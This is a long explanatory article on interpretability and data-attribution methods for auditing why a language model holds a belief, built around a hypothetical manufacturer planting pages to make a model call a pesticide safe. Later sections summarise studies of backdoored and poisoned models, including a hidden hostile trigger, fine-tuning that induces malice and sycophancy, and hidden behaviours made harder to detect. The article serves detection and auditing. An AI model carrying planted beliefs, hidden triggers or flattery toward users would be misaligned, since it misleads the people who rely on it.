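Researchers can check the contribution of particular training data without full retraining by using unlearning, which trains the finished model to lose what it learned from that data. In earlier work, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to compare which kinds of training data support a model's social and technical abilities. Unlearning whole categories of text could help when the grounds for a belief are spread across many documents, because it tests the documents' combined effect, which can't be found by adding up their separate scores.

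But unlearning is an unreliable substitute for retraining. Matlin and colleagues point out that the lost behaviour can return after the model trains on independent facts, which suggests that unlearning suppressed it rather than removing it. Unlearning can also damage knowledge of neighbouring topics. If the marketing model stopped calling the pesticide safe after unlearning the planted pages, the cause might be a general loss of knowledge about pesticides, so an auditor would need to check that it could still answer questions about similar products. Matlin and colleagues recommend using unlearning only to screen candidates, and retraining to test them.

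### Whether the document is good evidence

The methods in these experiments score how well a document matches the model's output or how much it affected the model. Neither score depends on whether the document is reliable. If a model had learned from the ghostwritten glyphosate review, retracting the review would not by itself have changed its influence score.

The auditor has to judge reliability separately, by finding out who wrote a document, who paid for it and what data it is based on. Attribution can make this practical by narrowing millions of documents to a few hundred. Ruis and colleagues found that Wikipedia and trivia sites were among the most influential sources for factual questions. These sites mostly repeat claims from elsewhere, so the auditor would often have to follow their references to reach the evidence.

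An auditor would learn more by using both a keyword search and an influence method than by using either alone. If the keyword search finds sound trials but the influence method ranks the planted pages far above them, the claim may well be true, though the model probably believes it for a bad reason. If both methods find only the planted pages, the auditor has no support for the claim from the training data. If the influence method finds mostly passing mentions of the product, the model may be guessing, and the auditor could test this by asking about an invented product with a similar name.

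## What circuit analysis shows about how an answer is produced

Circuit analysis examines a trained model while it is answering. If a user's remark makes the model call a pesticide safe, there should be a path from the remark to the answer in the model's activations. An auditor can look for that path without seeing the training data.

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, for example from "Eiffel Tower" to the end of a sentence. The MLP processes each token separately, using thousands of neurons that each compute one number. Both parts add their results to the list of numbers that represents the token, so later layers can use anything that earlier layers added.

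### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones matter. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used it to study factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their procedure compares three runs. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Clean run. The model reads the prompt and answers "Paris". The researchers save its activations.
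2. Corrupted run. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so "Paris" becomes unlikely.
3. Patched run. They add the same noise, but restore the saved activations at one token in one layer. The later layers then continue from this mixture.

The effect of the restored activations $h$ is the probability they bring back:

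$$\text{effect}(h) = P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. If restoring the activations at "Tower" in layer 15 raises the probability to 0.45, their effect is 0.40, which is more than half of what the noise removed. Repeating the patched run for every token and layer maps where the information that leads to "Paris" is at each stage.

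Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (here, "Tower"), mostly from MLPs, and in the late layers at the end of the prompt, where attention mattered more. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They then edited the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

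Researchers can also use a second prompt instead of noise. If copying an activation from a run about the Colosseum into a run about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries information about which landmark the question concerns. But patching does not show what that information is. An activation is a list of numbers that might represent France, iron towers and tourism all at once, and an auditor who wants to know a model's reasons needs to separate them.

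### Attribution graphs

Neurons seemed like the natural units for separating them, but many appeared to respond to unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use features instead, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. Their method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt in five steps:

1. Replace the MLPs. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from a large pool of features, with a penalty for using many features at once. Their version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
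2. Correct the differences. For the chosen prompt, they add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. Trace the contributions. They calculate how much each feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
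4. Prune the graph. They remove whatever has little influence on the answer.
5. Test it. They suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

Freezing attention makes the third step simple, because each direct contribution becomes a multiplication. If $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$, then

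$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the total input to $t$, which becomes active if this exceeds a threshold. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the input of "Texas".

A feature can also influence the answer through several intermediate features. To account for this, the researchers ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale those entering each feature so that they add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix $M$ and add up the paths of every length:

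$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

$M$ contains the direct connections, $M^2$ contains the paths with two steps, and so on. Pruning keeps the parts of the graph with the most total influence on the answer. It typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes but reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by only 20%. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand and label the groups.

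### An inference through Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model first identifies the state and then recalls its capital, rather than only repeating a memorized sentence. In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and the word "capital" activates features that make the model likely to name a capital city. The "Texas" features and the capital-city features together lead to "Austin".

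The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

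The model's ground for answering Austin is an inference from the state. Replacing one state with another changed the answer to match, as we would expect if the model was using the state as a premise. This is better evidence than suppression alone, which might change an answer simply by damaging the model.

An active "Texas" feature alone would not have established this. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Likewise, features for "trial" and "nerve damage" might be active whether a model represents that a trial found nerve damage or ruled it out. An auditor has to work out how the concepts fit together, and interventions like the California swap can help.

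The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that works alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. In the California experiment, the answer changed even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut was too weak to preserve "Austin" against that intervention. In other cases parallel routes may contribute more equally, and an auditor who stopped after finding one plausible route could mistake it for the whole explanation.

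### A sense of familiarity

Lindsey and colleagues also studied what determines whether the model answers a question. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responded that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The graph suggests that the model declines by default. Features for being unable to answer become active whenever a user asks a question, and other features mark names as unfamiliar unless something suppresses those features.

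Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which inhibit the features for being unable to answer, so the model says "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

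This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. The researchers suggest that the model recognized Karpathy's name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could name one of his papers. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, whose name did not activate the known-answer features.

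Familiarity with a name gives the model a reason to attempt an answer, but little or no support for any particular answer. People do something similar when a name feels familiar and they assume the details will come to them. The pesticide's manufacturer could plant thousands of pages that might make the product's name familiar without saying anything about, for example, its effects on children. Asked about those effects, the model might then guess where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

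The evidence for this mechanism is less complete than the evidence for the Texas step. The researchers expected the model to decline the question about Jordan when they activated the features for unknown names, but it did not. They also had to push features far beyond their ordinary levels to get interesting effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Where the trace stops

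Ameisen and colleagues traced how a smaller, 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features about basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either route strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other route.

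The graph shows why the model answered basketball rather than football, but it only goes back as far as the connection between Jordan and basketball. The model stores that connection in its weights, and the graph doesn't show whether the model learned it from match reports, encyclopedias or shoe advertisements. Similarly, the trace shows the model looking up the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but contains none of the evidence for it.

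When the evidence for an answer is in the prompt, circuit analysis can trace the answer back to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. The model chose visual disturbances. Features for the pregnancy and the blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model chose decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder and bile ducts, another diagnosis the model had represented.

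This is close to the record of the model's reasons that an auditor would want. The trace leads from particular observations to a diagnosis, and then to a question that would help confirm it. But the connection between high blood pressure and preeclampsia is a stored association, and the graph would not show whether the model learned it from obstetrics textbooks or an internet forum.

The hint model is the easiest of the three pesticide models to identify with a graph, because the basis for its belief is in the conversation. Lindsey and colleagues used a graph to trace one arithmetic answer back to a user's hint. The trial model and the marketing model might have almost identical graphs, both running from the pesticide's name to "safe".

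### How far to trust a graph

The published cases are ones where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model is doing. They warn that failing to find a problem this way is only modest evidence that a model is safe. So an auditor who finds no path from a user's hint to the answer can't rule out that the hint had an effect.

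One reason graphs fail is that the features reproduce the model imperfectly. In the 18-layer model, the replacement without error terms chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens the original predicted with high confidence. Error terms make the outputs identical but leave gaps in the explanation, because an error term has effects but no traceable cause. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters, because nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term.

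Two models can also produce identical outputs through different mechanisms. To test for this, the researchers made the same change to both models' activations and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew with each layer, so a long chain of features is less reliable than a single link. Still, the graphs were a fair guide to which features affected which. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

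A graph built with frozen attention also leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B (1945). According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text following the letter B. But the graph takes as given that attention selected that option over the other two, which is what needs explaining. The researchers found other features that respond to correct options, but could only conjecture how attention used them.

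This could mislead someone auditing the hint model. Attention might copy the word "harmless" from the user's remark into the answer, and the graph would show the copying but not the reason for it. The model might have selected the remark because it came from the user, because it was the last opinion in the conversation, or because the user claimed years of experience. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adding these explanations to the graphs.

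The best reply to these problems is that researchers use graphs to form hypotheses and then test them on the original model. But some tests are weaker than they look, because the way the interventions work guarantees that changes to features in the earliest affected layers match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

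Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *WASD* that a feature can score highly in a graph without being necessary or sufficient for the answer. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and fixed the three, five or ten highest-scoring features from a graph at chosen activations. They then altered the prompt, for example by adding a neutral phrase at the start. The model kept its original answer in 31% to 50% of cases. When they instead fixed sets of components selected to preserve the answer, the model kept it in 92% to 93% of cases.

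That result is more useful for controlling a model than for explaining it. The method sets each component to 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, and so large an increase might produce an answer by a route that the model would not normally use. There is also no reason to expect ten features to be enough when a graph has hundreds. But the result should discourage auditors from treating a short list of high-scoring features as the model's reason.

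### Automatic descriptions

Interpreting one graph takes an experienced researcher an hour or two, and testing the interpretation takes longer. An auditor examining thousands of answers would need to automate this work. Outside researchers can at least produce the graphs, since several groups have built versions for open models, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research.

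*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling of components. For each component, the system calculates which input words contributed to its activation and which possible answers it made more likely. The system groups components with similar patterns, and language models then describe each group. To score a description, another language model uses it to predict the group's pattern.

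The researchers tested the system on the Dallas question with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Across eight groups, the automatic descriptions predicted the relevant input words about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted effects on the answer better than the human labels did, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.65.

A simpler approach also works on questions of this kind. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, sort individual features into groups based on their descriptions. For 97 of 100 questions that required an intermediate state or country, it found a group for the intermediate step. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. Labelling a heavily pruned graph cost about five cents.

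The same system was too coarse for arithmetic, where its labels missed structure already found by hand. The researchers also searched without a particular question in mind. They labelled 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text, had a language model pick ten for human review, and found two interesting ones. A search like this could show an auditor where to look, but the capital questions are an easy test because the correct intermediate step is well known. In a real audit, a fluent label could describe a step that the model does not take.

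### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues treated their successful edits as support for their account of where a model stores facts. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested that reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they compared how strongly activation patching pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer changed the fact. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where patching had shown little effect.

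Patching restores a fact while ordinary editing replaces it, so the researchers considered whether ordinary editing was the wrong comparison. They tried several variants of editing, including erasing the fact and making the model give the right answer despite a noisy prompt. Patching results were related to editing success in only one variant, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

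Defenders of patching can reply that it finds where information about the Eiffel Tower passes through the model during an ordinary answer, while an edit only has to add a signal for "Rome" strong enough to overcome the signal for "Paris". The edit could do that from several layers. On this view, an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the original fact.

On this reply, patching can still describe how a model recalls a fact, but a successful edit can't confirm where the model stored it. Suppose an auditor's trace suggests that the marketing model looks up "safe" in layer 15. Editing layer 15 may not be the best way to correct the belief, and a successful edit there would not prove that the trace was right.

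It would help explain this if many components contribute to a fact, because patching may highlight some of them while an edit works through others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the storage was spread out but still readable.

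### Are individual neurons readable after all?

Several researchers, including Shone and Dunlap (working with Anthropic), argued in late 2026 that the field gave up on neurons too early. Returning to neurons matters for audits because a graph built from a model's own neurons avoids the errors that come from using a separate network to approximate the MLPs. Arora and colleagues already use neurons in their automatic system.

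Older evidence suggested that few neurons had a single clear meaning. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that these results were largely due to early models and tools. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

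Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common history, according to Cammarata. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. A language model given written descriptions of the neurons could distinguish text that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The descriptions did worse on a harder test, in which activations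 predicted from them replaced a neuron's real ones and repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's computation. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

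An auditor can also use the J-lens to look for intermediate steps such as "Texas" without a full graph. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds such steps more reliably. Detecting a concept does not establish that the model used it, so the auditor would still have to intervene to test that.

A complete trace of a large model could contain far more neurons than anyone could examine, even if each one is understandable on its own. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep their loss within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The measurement concerns how many neurons take part, so it does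 not contradict the finding that most have one main job.

In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. But they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Knowing exactly what a neuron contributes to an answer can still reveal little about the grounds for that answer. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An auditor who found a neuron that promotes "safe" would likewise need to trace what activated it, and the source might be the pesticide's name.

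## Tracing internal features back to training data

An attribution graph for the answer "safe" might end at a stored link between the pesticide's name and a feature for low toxicity, without showing which documents created that link. Ordinary data attribution identifies documents, but it starts from the loss on the answer and skips the steps inside the model. In 2026 several groups combined the two approaches by starting from an internal component, such as a feature or an attention head, and looking for the training examples that produced it.

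### Replacing the loss in the influence formula

The query gradient in the standard influence formula doesn't have to come from a loss. It can be the gradient of any quantity $f(\theta)$ that varies smoothly with the weights, such as how strongly a feature responds to the pesticide's name. If a document $z$ counts for slightly more in training, $f$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

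A positive score means the document strengthened the feature. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient of the document's loss. Nothing else in the formula changes, so approximations such as EK-FAC still work.

For a feature or probe with direction $v$, the quantity is

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x; \theta)$$

where $a_\ell(x; \theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ when the model reads the prompt $x$. For an attention head, $f$ can be a score for how well the head does its job, such as the average share of its attention that goes to the preceding token.

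A feature score can miss documents that a loss score would catch. For example, a feature's activation at layer 20 does not depend on the weights in layer 21 or later. If the auditor estimates curvature one layer at a time, as EK-FAC does, a document that affected the answer only by changing those later weights will get a feature score of zero.

### Attention heads in small models

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced two kinds of attention head back to training data in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. One kind attends to the preceding token, and the other, called an induction head, continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a prompt mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains "Dr" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

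To measure an induction head, the researchers gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens, so that memorized phrases could not help. They calculated how strongly the head promoted the token that had followed the current one the first time. They computed the gradients and curvature only for the head's own weights. For each model, they scored every training sample from the period when the head formed, roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million samples.

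They tested the scores by retraining the models. Blocking the model from learning from the highest-scoring samples (at most 10% of the total) delayed or weakened the heads. When they instead inserted extra copies of those samples, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples made almost no difference. In a stricter control, samples matched for repeated word sequences, subject area and other properties also had less effect than the samples the method had chosen.

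Many of the top samples were XML, LaTeX, database rows or junk, such as "Aczg" repeated. This makes sense because a model can predict such text well by copying. An auditor who looked for documents about a relevant topic would not have found them.

The head scores ended up at similar levels whether the researchers removed the top samples or duplicated them. Induction heads kept developing even when the model learned nothing from 95% of the samples during part of the formation period. The top samples therefore affected how soon the heads formed more than whether they formed. Many other samples could have led to the same heads, which is another case of overdetermination. Similarly, a planted page could have a high score for a feature that the model would have developed without it.

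The interventions also changed how much the models as a whole used earlier text to predict later text. They used it less when the heads formed late and more when the heads formed early. This comes close to a full chain from documents to a component to behaviour, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have caused both changes.

In the largest model, some heads stopped acting as induction heads during the interventions and others started, so an auditor who traced a single head could miss a mechanism that had moved to another. The scores also leave out documents that affect a head indirectly, by changing earlier components that feed into it. The researchers calculated scores for OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion weights but did not retrain those models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million weights.

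### Directions for traits

An auditor who wants to know why a model gives malicious advice must, with ordinary influence functions, start from a particular malicious reply, and most of the words in that reply have little to do with malice. In one example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech law. The training examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest involved legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers replaced the loss with a direction for an "evil" persona, the top examples involved slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

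A model with two weights shows how this can happen. The first weight controls the low-toxicity feature, and the second controls the stock phrase "it is safe". We ignore curvature and set the gradient of the query loss to $(-1, -3)$. A planted page about the pesticide has the gradient $(-2, 0)$, and a page about ladders that uses the stock phrase has $(0, -2)$. Taking the dot product with the query gradient gives the planted page a score of 2 and the ladder page a score of 6. The auditor could instead use the gradient of the feature, $(1, 0)$, and flip the sign of the dot product to measure how much training on each page raises the feature. The planted page then still scores 2, but the ladder page scores 0.

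Kowal and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to misbehave. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or incorrect mathematics. Training on such narrow material can also make a model malicious on other subjects. The researchers ranked the training examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and had a language model rate the retrained model's replies for evil from 0 to 100.

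On all four datasets, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training only on the highest-scoring examples raised the rating. It was about 1 after training on the full insecure code dataset, but about 10 after training on a highly ranked subset containing a fifth of the data or less. Concept Influence also did better than ordinary influence functions when the trait was sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), though a simpler method did even better on two of the datasets.

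Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions. The large speed gains come from two approximations that other researchers had already used, and that Kowal and colleagues derive from their formula by dropping the curvature and then most of the gradient calculation:

| Method | Score for a training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Loss gradient, curvature and training gradient | 1,161 |
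| Concept Influence | Concept gradient, curvature and training gradient | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | $v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$ | 142 |
| Vector filter | $v \cdot a(x, y)$ | 57 |

Here $y$ is the answer in the training example and $y'$ is the answer the model would already give to the same prompt. The two fast methods do not estimate what would happen if an example were left out of training. The vector filter only measures how strongly the concept is active when the model reads the example. It sometimes failed completely on the incorrect mathematics, presumably because reading a wrong sum does not activate the concept of evil, even if training on wrong sums has bad effects.

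When the training data resemble the unwanted behaviour, the fast methods can be enough. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on real conversations from a public dataset, which raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest kept the rating at 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

Models built for such tests may be easier to study than ordinary ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined models with deliberately trained behaviours and found that small choices in training strongly affected how well interpretability tools worked on them. Mixing the data for these behaviours into a model's normal later training, instead of adding a separate round at the end, often made the behaviours harder to detect. The paper did not test data attribution, but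 Concept Influence relies on the same kinds of internal directions.

### A behaviour nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) avoids that problem by studying a behaviour that appeared by accident. OLMo 2 7B went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked accepted and the other rejected. Afterwards it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused.

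The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model's answer had changed in this way. They ran the old and new answers through the earlier version of the model and averaged the differences in activation to get a direction $b$ for the behaviour. They did the same with the two answers in each training pair, and scored the pair by how closely the directions matched:

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(b,\; a(\text{accepted}) - a(\text{rejected})\big)$$

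The method does not use gradients. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. A language model had chosen the accepted answers, and it had apparently picked the wrong one in many of these pairs.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the preference training reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Filtering with the probe worked better than with a gradient method or a language model that scored answers for toxicity, although both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

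Twenty models wrote the answers in the training pairs, and dropping the four that seemed most responsible reduced the behaviour by 84%. This is weaker evidence about the source, because each ranking method gave a different set of four.

Goodfire also added the direction $b$ to the earlier model's activations, which made it comply with the same kind of request. Together, the two tests show that the direction can produce the behaviour and that the high-scoring pairs helped cause it. Neither test establishes that the pairs caused the behaviour through that direction, since they could have changed the model in other ways.

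Refusal may be an unusually easy case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove habits that OLMo 3 picked up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. The researchers used EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a language model to choose which documents to remove. For most habits, removing those documents worked no better than removing random ones, though refusal was the main exception. Training on coding examples alone also brought out many of the habits, and the researchers suspect that almost any fine-tuning data can shift the model into acting like an assistant.

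The methods did better on a control test where the source was known. After training on equal amounts of harmful financial advice and harmless text, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing half the data at random lowered this to 13.9%. Using EK-FAC to choose what to remove lowered it to 12.2%, using a probe lowered it to 2.7%, and having a language model read and rate the documents lowered it to zero. Reading the documents works when the harm is visible in the text, but it might not help against a manufacturer's pages that look like independent advice.

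### A formula for refusal

An auditor may not know which component to trace. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first fitted a simple formula that predicts when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will refuse a request, and then traced changes in that formula to training examples. They chose 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted one weight for each:

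$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

$X$ contains the features' activations on a set of test prompts, $Y$ contains the log probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't", and $\lambda$ keeps the fitted weights from becoming too large. The researchers then simulated one training step on each of 200 examples and estimated the change in $W$:

$$\Delta W \approx \frac{\partial W}{\partial X}\Delta X + \frac{\partial W}{\partial Y}\Delta Y$$

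The first term covers changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the second covers changes in how readily it refuses them. Some training examples had side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog made features for violent scenes count more towards refusal, but it also made a feature for copyright requests count more towards compliance.

These results describe the fitted formula, which approximates the model poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned one version of the model on all 200 examples and another without those that the method had flagged and a person had judged to be misdirected. The first version handled 79.5% of 200 test prompts correctly and the second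 84.0%, a difference of nine prompts, while the original model had scored 85.0%. They trained each version once and did not test whether removing random examples would have had a similar effect.

### From a document to a belief

A complete trace for the pesticide would have to connect a document to a feature and the feature to the answer. If $a$ is the activation of the low-toxicity feature when the model reads the auditor's question, the part of a document's effect that passes through this feature is approximately

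$$\frac{\partial \log p(\text{safe})}{\partial a} \times \frac{da}{d\varepsilon}$$

Circuit analysis can estimate how much a feature affects the model's output, and feature-based attribution can estimate how much a training page affects the feature. Suppose that one more copy of a planted page would raise the feature's activation by 0.002, and that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the log probability of "safe". The page then adds 0.001 to the log probability through this feature. If the standard influence formula puts the page's total effect at 0.004, three quarters of that effect comes through other routes.

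None of these studies calculated such a product for a factual belief, or traced the component behind a single fact to its training data. Chen and colleagues studied a skill, Kowal and colleagues studied traits, and Goodfire and Habibi and colleagues studied refusal. Sindlinger and colleagues tested individual facts, but used the loss as the query.

Facts could be harder to trace than traits because a single fact may not have its own component. Earlier researchers used gradients to find "knowledge neurons" that seemed to store particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated their method on 20 prompts and found several of the same neurons for nearly every fact. Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The neurons apparently affected how information moved through the model without storing the facts.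 Tracing them to training data would lead to the documents that taught the model this general routine, and probably not to the documents about the fact.

To avoid this, the auditor could take a probe's direction for truth, have the model read "The pesticide is safe", and set $f$ to the probe's output. The highest-scoring documents should then be those that made the model represent the statement as true, whatever words they used. The probe's output would fit the definition of a belief better than the loss on one word. But the scores would be misleading if the model did not use the internal state that the probe measures.

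The auditor must already know which concept to trace. Building a direction requires examples of the behaviour or a statement to test, and an auditor who has never heard of the pesticide has neither. Kowal and colleagues avoided this requirement in a toy experiment with a 33-million-weight model that wrote children's stories but turned hostile when its input contained a hidden trigger. They compared the model's features before and after the hostile training and traced the new ones to the training data. They chose these features without using any knowledge of the trigger, and the resulting ranking separated the hostile examples from the ordinary ones almost perfectly.

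Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) extends the search to ordinary preference data, using a model's internal concepts to predict, before training starts, what the model will learn. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned. The researchers used them to find behaviours that few people would think to test for, such as inventing web links on sensitive topics and flattering users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. They could only partly remove either behaviour.

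To test the method, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the training answers. This made the model mention goblins in about half of its replies, and the method found and removed the cause. A planted claim about one pesticide would be harder to notice because it would change the answers to only a few questions.

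## Testing whether one belief rests on another

A belief can rest on other beliefs as well as on training documents. A model might believe a pesticide is safe because it believes trials found no harm. An auditor can test this directly by changing or removing the belief about the trials and checking whether the belief about safety changes. McCain's interventionist account of grounds calls for this kind of test.

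Suppose researchers edit a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and then ask it four other questions:

| Question | Answer before the edit | Expected answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What time zone is the tower in? | Central European Time | Japan Standard Time |
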